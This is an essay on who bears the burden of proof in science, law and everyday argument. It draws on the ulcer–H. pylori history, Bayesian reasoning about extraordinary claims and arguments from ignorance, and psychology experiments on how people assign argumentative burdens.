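Dare and Kingsbury's main example of a misplaced burden comes from medicine. In the early 1980s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and they prescribed a bland diet and antacids, and later acid-reducing drugs. In 1983 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report evidence linking ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one of Marshall's studies, every participant with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium, and everyone with the bacterium had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected his report for its 1983 annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. Marshall even swallowed the bacteria to give himself gastritis. In 1988 he and Warren ran a trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment, and Dare and Kingsbury say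 it clearly demonstrated the role of the bacterium. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

Dare and Kingsbury think doctors were wrong to treat the acid theory as the default and place too heavy a burden on its rival. Many scientists would reply that a new theory should have more to prove. Dare and Kingsbury agree that its supporters often have more work to do, but only because others have already gathered evidence for the old theory. On their view, both theories must meet the same standard, just as two students assigned a twenty-page essay must each hand in twenty pages, even if one starts the week with fifteen written.

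They add that a consensus is only shorthand for the evidence behind it, not itself evidence that a theory is true. This may be right for specialists who can examine the studies themselves, but it seems too strong for everyone else. Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that a relevant expert's opinion can be very informative, because experts are more likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false. A patient in 1982 who knew only that most specialists blamed acid had some reason to blame acid too.

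Dare and Kingsbury also qualify their verdict. They quote Kimball Atwood, a critic of the usual story, who says that the existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and were remarkably free of side effects. The antibiotics did have side effects, some of which resembled the symptoms of the disease. Dare and Kingsbury concede that, if Atwood is right, it may have been legitimate to demand more evidence for the bacterial theory, because patients' safety was at stake as well as the truth.

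This concession makes more sense for prescribing than for believing. A doctor in 1984 could have thought that bacteria probably caused ulcers and still prescribed acid-reducing drugs until someone showed that antibiotics worked better. The side effects of antibiotics were not evidence about what caused ulcers. Letting Marshall present his study at a meeting would not have endangered any patients either. The healing rate is also only part of the medical case, since it does not include how many of the ulcers came back.

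### Do beliefs need a threshold?

For Dare and Kingsbury, everyone in a truth-directed inquiry has the same burden. Hahn and another psychologist, Mike Oaksford, doubt that the idea of a burden is much use there. A court has to convict or acquit, so it needs to know how much evidence is enough. People who only want to know what is true can adjust their confidence with each piece of evidence, without ever deciding whether they have reached a threshold. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, argue that theorists have overextended the burden of proof because they assume people simply accept or reject a claim. According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford have also accused theorists of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to ordinary conversation.

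That article defends the legal model with an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law. A property owner wants someone to invest in his property, and a rival advises against it. If the investor remains in doubt, she will keep her money, so the rival can win without saying a word. But the rival wins only because the investor has to decide what to do with her money. If she only wanted to know whether the property would make a profit, her doubt would leave her undecided, and neither man would win. The example therefore fits Hahn and Oaksford's view at least as well as it fits the legal model.

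People do sometimes say flatly that a system is safe, which seems to require a certain level of confidence. Suppose that level is 0.9 and the evidence makes the probability of safety 0.7. Then A is not entitled to say that the system is safe, and B is not entitled to say that it is unsafe, since the probability of that is only 0.3. Aijaz and colleagues do not claim that such a threshold exists, only that it would be the same for both sides. So whether A and B have equal burdens or none, neither can win just because the other has failed.

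### Extraordinary claims

Claims can be held to the same standard even if some start out more probable than others. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. He thought testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a shorter version in the 1980s: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." This sounds like an uneven burden, and people often use it as one.

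Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, explains what is right about the slogan. It tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence express the prior, which is the probability someone gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

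Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, so the odds that a randomly chosen person has it are 1 to 999. A test detects every case and gives a false alarm for one healthy person in a thousand, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 1,000 to 999, or roughly even. If a million people took the test, it would correctly identify 1,000 sick people and wrongly flag 999 healthy ones. A positive result from this very good test raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 50%, but a doctor still could not tell whether the patient was sick.

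Suppose the doctor wants to be 95% sure before she says anything. She would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to say that a patient has the disease, but she needs no test to say that the patient is healthy, because she is already 99.9% sure of that. The standard is 95% in both cases, and she has evidence in both, since she knows how rare the disease is. This is the same situation as that of the two students, with the prior in place of the fifteen pages.

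The prior depends on a person's background knowledge, so the same claim can be extraordinary to one person and ordinary to another. If the patient has just returned from a town where half the population has the disease, the odds start even, and the same positive result raises them to 1,000 to 1. A doctor who does not know about the trip will draw a different conclusion from the same test without making a mistake in reasoning.

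Extraordinary evidence can also look ordinary. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 4,391,207 has won a lottery with ten million tickets. Before reading this, nobody should have given that ticket more than one chance in ten million. But if the newspaper prints the correct number 99 times out of 100, and a misprint is equally likely to produce any other number, readers should now be about 99% sure that the ticket won. A misprint would almost certainly have produced a different number, so the report has a likelihood ratio of nearly a billion. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work after Bayes's death, used newspaper reports of lotteries to argue against Hume. Weaker evidence can also add up. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000, but three witnesses who agreed on their story beforehand provide little more evidence than one.

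Someone who dismisses a claim as extraordinary therefore needs grounds for giving it a low prior. Many doctors in 1983 had such grounds, because they thought bacteria could not live in stomach acid. It may have been reasonable for them to doubt Marshall and Warren at first, but they should have become less sceptical as the evidence came in.

Ignoring background knowledge and starting every dispute at 50% may not be fairer, because what counts as an even start depends on how people describe the possibilities. Hahn and Oaksford give the example of an urn that contains white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where half the coloured balls are red and half are blue. An even start gives white a probability of one half if the possibilities are "white" and "coloured", but one third if they are "white", "red" and "blue". They conclude that nobody can be neutral about everything at once. This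 does not worry them much, because anyone who keeps drawing balls from the urn will get closer to the right answer from either starting point.

People with different priors can also agree on how strong an argument is. Hahn and Oaksford distinguish the force of an argument, meaning how much it should change someone's mind, from how convinced the person ends up. One doctor may end up 50% confident and another 99.9%, but both can accept that the test has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. With enough evidence their conclusions will converge, unless one of them started at exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence could change. In many disputes, possibly including those over forecasts about AI, the evidence runs out long before that, and people with different priors will still disagree.

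### When someone offers no argument

If B asks A for a good argument that the system is safe and A does not give one, B can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly this suggests that the system is unsafe. Suppose B starts at 50% and thinks the probability that A would offer a good argument is 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe, since people can sometimes make a good case for a bad product. The probability that A offers no good argument is then 0.2 if the system is safe and 0.7 if it is unsafe. The odds that the system is safe therefore go from even to 2 to 7, a probability of about 0.22.

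Now suppose B asks a stranger at a bus stop, who would offer a good argument with probability 0.10 if the system were safe and 0.05 if it were not. The stranger probably won't offer one in either case, so the lack of one should hardly change B's opinion.

| Who B asks | Chance of a good argument if the system is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | B's probability of "safe" after a good argument | B's probability of "safe" after silence |
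|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| A stranger | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

A good argument from the stranger would change B's belief nearly as much as one from A. The difference is almost entirely in what B can infer from their not giving one. A speaker's failure to give a good argument is a strong reason for doubt when the speaker would very probably have given one if the claim were true, and a weak reason otherwise.

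Logic textbooks usually treat reasoning from a lack of evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" is also an argument from ignorance, and people rely on such arguments whenever they take medicine. Some theorists say that the ghost argument is bad because it unfairly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn replies that this confuses cause and effect, because we can call the shift unfair only if we already know that the argument is poor.

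The likelihood ratio gives a better explanation. If nobody has tested the drug, a lack of reported side effects is equally probable whether or not the drug is safe, so it isn't evidence either way. If the drug were unsafe, fifty careful trials would probably have found side effects, so finding none is evidence that it is safe. The ghost argument is weak because we have no good way of detecting ghosts, so we would expect to fail to rule them out even if they didn't exist, and because most people already thought ghosts improbable.

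Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tested whether people judge such arguments in roughly this way. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the characters should be. The source of the evidence had the largest effect. Arguments with a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those with an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, 3.21. Positive arguments scored only slightly higher than negative ones, at 4.53 against 4.27. Readers also gave slightly higher ratings when the character was already "fairly convinced".

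The ghost argument is stranger than these negative arguments because it treats the failure to disprove a claim as evidence that the claim is true. Hahn and colleagues point out that even this can be good reasoning. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she says, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this tells you almost nothing. If everyone has replied, you can be sure that Smith will be there. Similarly, a train timetable lists every stop, so you can conclude that the train does not stop at a station that isn't listed.

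In a second experiment, 72 students rated arguments based on library catalogues, newspapers, timetables and hospital notes. When a library catalogue did not say that a book was missing from the shelf, the students were fairly willing to conclude that it was there, with an average rating of 6.16. When the catalogue did not say that a book was there, they were less willing to conclude that it was missing, with an average of 4.0. Across all four topics, arguments with the same structure as the ghost argument averaged 3.36. Hahn and colleagues note that this is significantly above zero, but zero was the bottom of the scale, so a few generous raters could have lifted the average above it. The variation between topics is more informative, because if people judged these arguments by their structure alone, it should not have mattered whether they were reading about a library or a newspaper.

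### When a weak argument is worse than none

A speaker who offers a weak argument has also failed to offer a strong one. Psychologists have found that weak evidence for a claim can make people less inclined to believe it, which they call the weak evidence effect. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* describes a study in which participants judged how likely public policies were to succeed. Those who read one weak piece of supporting evidence thought success less likely than those who read none, even though people who considered the evidence by itself agreed that it was supportive.

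Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less. Researchers have often treated this as an error, perhaps one that happens because a weak reason distracts people from better ones. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, argue that the reaction can be sensible if the speaker is trying to persuade. If a prosecutor calls one unimpressive witness, jurors may reasonably suspect that she had nobody better to call.

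To test this, they invented a game with five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less. Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one. Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. At face value, this supports that contestant's case, because the stick is longer than five inches. But if it is the longest of the five, the other four are at most six inches long and must average more than 4.75 inches for the overall average to exceed five, so the judge should lean towards "shorter".

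The researchers first asked 723 participants which stick they expected each contestant to show and then had them act as the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick only one inch from the midpoint, their average confidence in the contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so evidence that slightly favored the claim had made them doubt it. The other third averaged 50.1, which is almost exactly neutral.

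This is good evidence that people's response to a weak argument depends on what they expect from the speaker. It does not quite show that the expectation causes the response, because the researchers measured participants' expectations rather than assigning them at random. People who think harder about the contestants' motives may also differ in other ways. First asking participants to imagine being a contestant may also have strengthened the effect. But the logic does not depend on the experiment. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) argues mathematically that weak evidence can have paradoxical effects even on a perfectly rational observer, as long as people report results selectively.

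The game was also simpler than most arguments. Its judges knew that the contestants could see all five sticks and wanted to win. In a conversation, a speaker may not know the best argument for a claim, or may explain it badly. A weak argument from the company's chief engineer might reasonably make B more worried about the system, but the same argument from the stranger at the bus stop should not.

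### "I haven't seen it justified"

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks that "burden of proof" is a bad way to frame questions about what to believe. In his view, other people don't have to supply the exact arguments that would convince you, and it is your job to work out whether their claim is true. He advises people to say, "I don't believe it, and I haven't seen it justified," rather than, "I haven't seen this justified, so I don't believe it."

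The two sentences differ only in how they connect their halves, but the first infers something from other people's silence. That inference is sound when the silence is informative, as it was when A could not make a case for the system. Shah allows for such cases but thinks they are uncommon in the discussions he sees. He may be right about casual conversation, where most speakers are more like the stranger. He seems less likely to be right about a claim that well-informed people have tried for years to support, because by then we would expect to have heard a good argument if there was one.

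Shah's wording also makes unsupported disbelief easier to notice. Someone who has no grounds for a low prior and has learned nothing from the silence should be undecided.

Someone replied to Shah that people often make claims because they want to change laws or social norms. Since nobody has time to review every claim, they argued, it is reasonable to consider only those that someone has argued for fairly well. Shah agreed, but thought that people who do this should say they are not looking into the other claims, rather than that they disbelieve them.

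This distinction might have helped the organisers of the 1983 gastroenterology meeting. A committee with 67 reports cannot investigate each one thoroughly, and it may have to turn some away because they look unpromising. But if the members rejected Marshall's report without looking into it, they learned nothing about what causes ulcers and had no reason to become more confident that the cause was acid.

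## When does a speaker or a listener owe evidence?

A and B may need equally good evidence for their beliefs without owing each other an account of it. A owes B an account only if something has happened between them, most obviously that A said something. Several philosophers and rhetoricians have tried to explain how speaking could create this obligation.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting

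Promising is the clearest case of an act that creates a duty. If I promise to help you move house, I take on a duty to help that I may not have had before. The philosopher Robert Brandom gives a similar account of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Suppose a cyclist tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed. On Brandom's account, she permits the driver to rely on her statement, repeat it and draw conclusions from it. She also commits herself to showing that she was entitled to make it, if someone properly challenges her.

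The driver can turn round without checking the bridge because the cyclist has taken responsibility for what she said. If he tells a second driver who doubts it, he can refer her to the cyclist. A statement can therefore be repeated many times while the person who first made it remains responsible for defending it.

Brandom thinks people treat each other as entitled to many claims by default, such as "I have ten fingers", and need to justify them only when a real conflict arises, so not every "Why?" is a proper challenge. Someone who says that the bridge is open creates such a conflict, but they have also made an assertion, so the cyclist can ask how they know.

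In *Commentary on Thomson*, the rhetoric scholar Kauffeld (1997) doubts that people typically take on a burden of proof by asserting something. He imagines a teacher who tells her class that she has always taken marks off late papers, except in documented emergencies. A student asks how they can know that. The teacher must be sincere and have grounds for what she said, but Kauffeld sees no reason she should have to produce them on the spot. He thinks she could properly reply, "Believe me."

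Kauffeld's other example is a homeowner who tells an obnoxious guest, "This is my home; you are to leave." The homeowner has plainly made an assertion, but it would be of little use for getting rid of guests if he had to fetch the deeds whenever one demanded them. Kauffeld takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the idea that people can use rights to justify restricting what others do, and he thinks rights could not serve this purpose if claiming one automatically created a burden of proof.

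These examples count against the slogan "whoever asserts must prove", but Brandom could accept both. The student has given no reason to think the teacher is wrong. If the student knew of a late paper that had received full marks, the teacher could no longer just say "Believe me." And if the guest produced a tenancy agreement with his own name on it, the homeowner would have to find the deeds.

### Persuading, proposing and accusing

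A speaker who wants to change someone's mind usually has to give reasons. Kauffeld thinks scholars have often confused this practical need with an obligation. If I want to sell you my bicycle, I may need to lower the price, but I don't owe you a discount.

To tell the two apart, Kauffeld borrows a test from the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock. People are obliged to do something when three things are true: others would foreseeably be harmed if they didn't, those others are counting on them to do it, and not doing it would make their words or conduct false. Kauffeld applies the test to a lecturer who thinks a student should take a mathematics course, although he would rather take art. She is not his official adviser. The student may be worse off if she fails to persuade him, but he is not relying on her to do so. If he asks what use the course would be and she tells him to think about it, she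 has not said or done anything false. She needs to give him reasons if she wants to persuade him, but on this test she does not owe him any.

Proposing, by contrast, obliges a speaker to be able to say why her proposal deserves consideration, according to Kauffeld's account, which Innocenti explains in *Constructing Effective Arguments*. Someone who proposes a policy at a school board meeting asks the others to spend time on it. They can presume that she has good reasons, because otherwise she would be risking their resentment for wasting that time. It would also be incoherent for her to say, "I propose this, but I cannot give you any reason for it." Many speakers accept this obligation openly, since an audience that knows a speaker will answer its doubts has less excuse for ignoring her.

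At this stage, she must show that the proposal is worth discussing, which is easier than showing that the board should adopt it. Similarly, Godden and Wells hold that only people who recommend an option must show that the group ought to take it.

Resentment can explain why speakers feel obliged to justify themselves, but it doesn't alone show that they are obliged, because people also resent unwelcome news. A junior accountant who reports that her company is insolvent may annoy everyone in the room while giving excellent reasons. To show that speakers have an obligation, Kauffeld needs cases in which the resentment would be fair. People who have sat through a pointless presentation do seem to have a fair complaint.

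An accusation takes up listeners' time, and if they believe it, the accused may lose money, friends or a job. In *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens in Acts of Proposing and Accusing* (1997), Kauffeld warns against applying legal ideas about presumption too hastily to other kinds of argument, especially deliberation about future action. A trial begins with an accusation, so its rules suit disputes about what somebody has done. They may not suit friends deciding where to go on holiday, since nobody stands accused.

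*A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002) compares two disputes, one about whether one of the speakers has dropped a vase and one about whether a train leaves at ten. In each, both speakers have taken a position and so have something to defend, but the one who stated a view first tries to shift the burden of proof to the other. This seems more or less acceptable in the train dispute but not in the vase dispute. A likely reason is that someone who says when a train leaves is offering help, and a listener who disagrees can reasonably say what he has heard. Someone who says "You broke it" and then "Prove you didn't" has threatened the other person's reputation and left that person to repair it.

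### Answering when asked

Some speakers are only answering a question, not making a proposal or an accusation. Suppose B asks A over dinner whether the new system is safe, and A says, "I think so." If B then says, "Prove it," A can reasonably reply that B only asked for an opinion. A has not taken up B's time or asked B to do anything. A should still be honest and have some grounds for the opinion. But if A publishes an article urging the company to release the system, A is asking thousands of readers to take the idea seriously, and they can fairly expect an argument.

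Kauffeld (1999), in *Dialectical tier argumentation as structured by proposing and advising*, finds that the burdens people typically take on in proposing and in advising are "strikingly different". Advice can still carry a heavy duty, because the recipient may act on it. If a customer asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe to take together, the customer is relying on her to prevent serious harm. But the customer mainly needs her answer to be right. She should check the interaction carefully before answering, but she need not explain the chemistry unless the customer wants to know.

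A speaker can move from answering to persuading during a conversation. If A adds "and you're foolish to worry about it", A is now criticising B's view and can't claim to have only answered a question. People sometimes make this shift without noticing, and are then surprised when the other person asks for evidence.

### When a claim is very plausible

Aijaz and colleagues describe three kinds of situation in which people can have reason to expect one side to do most of the arguing, even if they care only about the truth. In each case, this is because nobody has time to examine everything.

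When a reliable speaker says something plausible, a listener who doubts it should say why, because listeners can assume that the speaker has good grounds. This applies when a stranger introduces himself as Chris, or when a friend looks out of the window and says that it is raining. It also applies to the claim that dinosaurs are extinct, because if any were left, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

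The doubter can have the heavier burden even if the speaker's grounds are poor. Suppose your normally careful friend only glanced at the window before saying it was raining. Her evidence may be too weak to justify her belief, in which case she has failed a requirement that applies to her as a believer. But you still have more reason to trust her than to investigate the weather. A detective reconstructing that afternoon might have good reason to ask exactly what she saw, and if her answer was inadequate, your friend would have to find better support.

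Rescorla thinks that speakers must defend any assertion that someone questions. But if a guest at a party asked how he knows that his name is Michael, he says he would simply decline to answer. He thinks this breaks no rule of reasoned argument because he would be refusing to take part in one, just as someone who refuses to play chess breaks no rule of chess. Aijaz and colleagues reply with a case in which the conversation is already under way. A visitor comes to the door asking for Michael, the host does not know who that is, and Rescorla says, "My name is Michael." He is now helping to settle who should go to the door, and making him prove his name first would waste everyone's time. They admit that it makes little difference whether we say that he has no burden or that he is not arguing about his name.

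Scientists rely on the same principle when they build on earlier work. An astronomer can take for granted that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles without repeating the arguments for it. Aijaz and colleagues note that if astronomers had to restate those arguments every time, their confidence would have to rest on whichever ones they restated. The accumulated evidence is usually much stronger than anything that fits into an article's introduction.

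Aijaz and colleagues suspect that it makes sense to speak of the burden of proof shifting to a claim's doubters only when the evidence for the claim is good enough to settle what someone should believe or do. They imagine someone who is late for an appointment and comes to an unexpected fork in the road. If she finds good evidence that the appointment is to the left, anyone who wants her to go right should explain why she ought to reconsider. If the evidence makes left only slightly more likely, she has no reason to be less interested in new evidence for right than in new evidence for left.

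The burden also depends on whom the speaker is trying to reach. Aijaz and colleagues return to the pianist Steuermann, whom a stranger called a liar for saying he played twelve-tone music from memory. Onlookers who want to know whether anyone can do this can take Steuermann's word and ignore the stranger. But if Steuermann and the stranger want to reach agreement, Steuermann's word is no longer enough, because the stranger doubts it.

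### When a claim is outrageous

The burden falls on the speaker when the claim is surprising enough that listeners need a reason to spend time on it. Aijaz and colleagues give the examples of a scientist who reports achieving cold fusion, which would produce nuclear energy at around room temperature, and someone who says the Crimean War was faked. A speaker can also hide such a claim inside a question, such as "Do you think my successful cold fusion experiment will get publicity?" The listener does not have to answer before hearing evidence that the experiment succeeded.

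Someone who believes a conspiracy theory can dismiss every document that contradicts it as part of the fraud. A historian who tried to refute the theory that the Crimean War never happened, for example, might never finish. Asking the theory's supporter for evidence has at least some chance of moving the discussion forward.

A speaker does not have to prove a claim to get a hearing. Aijaz and colleagues think it might be enough to explain that the information came from an expert or a government leak, after which people who still deny the claim may have as much to explain as the speaker does. The organisers of the 1983 meeting could reasonably have ignored Barry Marshall's claim about bacteria and ulcers if he had offered only a hunch, but he had sent them a study. That was reason enough to consider an outrageous claim, whether or not it was enough to convince them.

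Waiting for the person who made a claim to support it can also be a mistake. If a sensational rumour is spreading through a town, people may believe it long before its source offers any evidence. Aijaz and colleagues accept that the quickest way to the truth may then be for someone else to rebut it at once, perhaps by discrediting the source. That person has no more to prove than before, but has a better chance of stopping the error.

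Putting the burden of proof on outrageous claims helps a group decide what to look at first. But when two groups disagree about what is outrageous, as A's engineers and B's critics do, the rule can't settle which of them should give evidence first. Each group can then use the rule to avoid listening to the other.

### Who knows, and who has a reason to tell

The third kind of situation arises when one person has evidence that the others lack. That person can usually share it faster than the others could find it. Aijaz and colleagues use the example of tax returns. Taxpayers know what they earned, so most tax authorities ask them to show it. If they don't, the authority's own estimate stands, even if the evidence for it is weak.

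Dare and Kingsbury find this arrangement striking because tax law is partly penal, and the state normally has to prove its case before punishing someone. They quote the reason in New Zealand's official guidelines, which is that the facts are mainly within the taxpayer's knowledge and the taxpayer controls the records.

They then compare it with the sale of a used car. The seller has driven the car for years and knows its faults, whereas the buyer may have taken it round the block once. If the burden always fell on the person with the best access to the evidence, the seller would have to show that the car was sound. But under the traditional rule of *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", the buyer has to find out. Dare and Kingsbury attribute this to the seller's obvious motive to keep quiet about the faults and the buyer's equally obvious motive to discover them.

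| | Who has the evidence | Who wants it to come out | Who has to find or supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | The taxpayer | The tax authority | The taxpayer |
| Used car, under *caveat emptor* | The seller | The buyer | The buyer |

The burden depends on access to the evidence in one case and on motive in the other. Dare and Kingsbury think both rules are legitimate because each helps to bring out the truth. That does not yet explain why the rules assign the burden in opposite ways, since many taxpayers also have something they would like to hide.

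A tax authority can audit people, and if they stay silent or lie, it can fine them and impose its own estimate. This gives them a reason to be honest that they might otherwise lack. A private buyer has much less power over a seller but can investigate more easily. A buyer can hire a mechanic to inspect one car before paying for it, but a tax office could not reconstruct the income of every household.

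Cost also matters. Dare and Kingsbury mention that disclosure laws are expensive to enforce, and that *caveat emptor* lets the state stay out of countless small sales. This is a good reason to have the rule and tolerate some ignorance, but it doesn't make the rule a way of finding the truth.

The burden can shift to a seller who is easier to hold to account. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a buyer finds a fault within six months and asks a car dealer for a repair, the dealer usually has to show that the fault was not there when they delivered the car. This rule does not apply when someone buys the same car from a neighbour. The dealer and the neighbour may know equally well what is wrong with the car, but a dealer sells many cars and can build the cost of repairs into the price.

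Neither rule alone is therefore enough when a speaker has both the evidence and a motive to hide it, as A might if A works for the company. Asking A to disclose the evidence makes sense only if someone can check it or penalise A for leaving things out, and B can be left to find it only if B has access to it.

### What a challenger owes

A listener who questions a claim can also take on duties. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, observe that theorists have studied the duties of people who defend a view much more than those of their critics. The paper focuses mainly on critics who only express doubt, since a critic who claims that the view is false has to defend that claim like anyone else.

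In van Laar and Krabbe's main example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure about the phosphorus, and Bruce asks why she doubts the investigation. He still owes her evidence, and they do not think he is trying to escape that duty. He wants to know what kind of evidence would help. Wilma should tell him if she can, because her answer may reveal what they need to settle first.

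Challenges vary in how much they help the speaker respond. "Are you sure?" gives Bruce almost no guidance. If Wilma asks whether he has tried a particular further test for phosphorus, he knows that he must either run it or explain why it is unnecessary. She could also accept that there is no phosphorus and ask whether arsenic might be taking its place. Bruce would then have to defend his unstated assumption that life requires phosphorus. Since most biologists accept this assumption, van Laar and Krabbe think that someone who challenges it should give an argument, perhaps by citing recent findings.

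A reason for doubt can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. In 2010 researchers reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow by using arsenic in place of phosphorus. Other scientists disputed the report, later experiments counted against it, and the journal retracted it in 2025. A critic who mentioned arsenic in 2011 would still have given Bruce something specific to investigate.

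The duty covers only reasons that the critic actually has. Someone who senses that an argument has gone wrong but can't say where should not have to keep quiet. They can say that they are not convinced and do not yet know why. This is less helpful than a precise objection, but it is more honest than inventing one, and it keeps the speaker from wasting time refuting a reason that nobody holds.

A critic should also apply the same standard to both sides. In a 2014 essay, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls failures to do this "isolated demands for rigor". His example is the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who supposedly thought that nobody can step into the same river twice, because the water is always changing. Oxen change too, so by that standard an ox bought last week is no longer the same ox, and the buyer doesn't own it. If Heraclitus gave up his own oxen as well,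 he would at least be consistent. But if he used the argument only when he wanted other people's oxen, he would be using a strict standard of identity as an excuse to steal them.

People do seem to raise their standards selectively. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Students on each side tended to think the study that agreed with them was better conducted, even though the researchers varied which method went with which result.

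One way to test a demand for evidence is to ask what else the critic would have to reject by the same standard. If B rejects every safety test that the company ran because the samples were small, B should not rely on a single alarming anecdote. But a critic can apply one standard and still ask for more evidence from one side, because the critic may already have good evidence for the other. The doctor, for example, needs no test to say that a patient probably doesn't have a rare disease. So a speaker who complains of an isolated demand for rigour should check what the critic already had reason to believe.

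*You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof* (2010), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes another way critics go wrong. Someone who does not want to accept evolution demands a video of an ape species turning into a human species, and treats the lack of one as a refutation. But the process took millions of years and happened before cameras existed, so there would be no video even if evolution were true, and its absence is no evidence against evolution. The critic has also ignored fossils and shared genes, which we *would* expect to find if humans and apes had common ancestors.

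A critic who has heard no other good evidence can remain unconvinced, but Yudkowsky argues that they should not demand the one kind of proof nobody could supply and treat everything else as worthless. This also limits the advice to give specific reasons for doubt. If Wilma says "I'd be persuaded by a further test for phosphorus", that is helpful if she would accept other good evidence instead. If she would accept nothing else and Bruce cannot run that test, she has made it impossible for him to answer.

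Speakers can also be unreasonable, since anyone with a weak case can complain that critics want too much. Critics can fairly ask such a speaker what evidence we should expect to find if the claim were true, and whether anyone has looked for it. If the speaker replies that the claim would leave no evidence at all, the critics were still reasonable to ask for some.

### Which speaker do people blame?

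Psychologists have studied which side of a dispute people expect to provide proof. For *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, Bailenson and Rips (1997) wrote nine short disputes about topics such as abortion, sport and college life. In one, Pat says that baseball has more breaks in the action than other sports, and Jim says that it has fewer. They take turns until each has made three claims. Half the readers saw a version in which Pat spoke first, and the other half saw the same six claims with Jim speaking first.

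The researchers asked 48 people to judge nine disputes each, choosing which speaker had "got more to do" to prove that he or she was correct. Participants chose the first speaker 58% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if order made no difference. A gap of this size is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

The first speakers did not have worse arguments. Another 23 people read the same claims in a jumbled list, without knowing who had made them or in what order, and rated how convincing each was on a seven-point scale. The first speakers' claims averaged 3.96 and the second speakers' 3.80. Swapping the speakers also let each side of every dispute go first.

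A third group, also of 48, read only one side of each dispute. Their ratings suggest that opening claims may seem weaker simply because they are part of an argument. The claims' average strength rating was 3.09 when people read them alone, 2.67 when they read them in a two-sided dispute, and 2.50 when they read them with only supporting claims from the same speaker. Perhaps seeing a speaker defend a claim makes people think it needs support, even when nobody has contradicted it.

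*Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments* (Bailenson, 1997) describes the 48 readers of the two-sided disputes as introductory psychology students who were native English speakers. It reports the same percentage and statistical result, so it seems to be a second account of one experiment rather than a replication.

In that experiment, the second speaker always had the last word, which could have explained the result. But in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), Bailenson and Rips had already found that people put more of the burden on whoever made the first claim, and Bailenson says this happened no matter who made the last one. They also found that a speaker could sometimes reduce their burden by ending with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?"

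Later work from the same line of research reaches similar conclusions. *Reasoning Dialogues*, a review of several findings, concludes that people's judgments about the burden of proof depend on a conversation's structure as well as its content. Dare and Kingsbury cite another article by Bailenson, from 2001, for the finding that people tend to place the burden on whoever starts an argument. Neither is an independent replication by another laboratory.

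Speaking first can be an advantage. Wright and Carlucci (2011) ran three experiments on people who discuss their memories of an event, and found that participants thought the first speaker more accurate and more confident than a later one. Participants were also more likely to report the first speaker's memory as their own. Speaking first may be more of a disadvantage in a dispute because opening a dispute seems confrontational, whereas describing an event seems informative, though no experiment described here tested that explanation directly.

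Bailenson and Rips's question may have measured something closer to what Kauffeld calls a practical need than to a duty. A person can have more "to do" to prove something because their case still needs much more support. A student who circled Pat's name may have meant that Pat was losing, not that Pat had a greater obligation than Jim to give evidence.

Even if the students meant that Pat had the greater obligation, they could have been wrong. Dare and Kingsbury make this point about all such studies, since they think people often put the burden in the wrong place. The experiment's design gives their suspicion some support. Pat and Jim each made an unprompted claim about baseball, offered two reasons for it and contradicted the other. The order in which they spoke doesn't affect how many breaks a baseball game has, and on Brandom's account both have something to defend.

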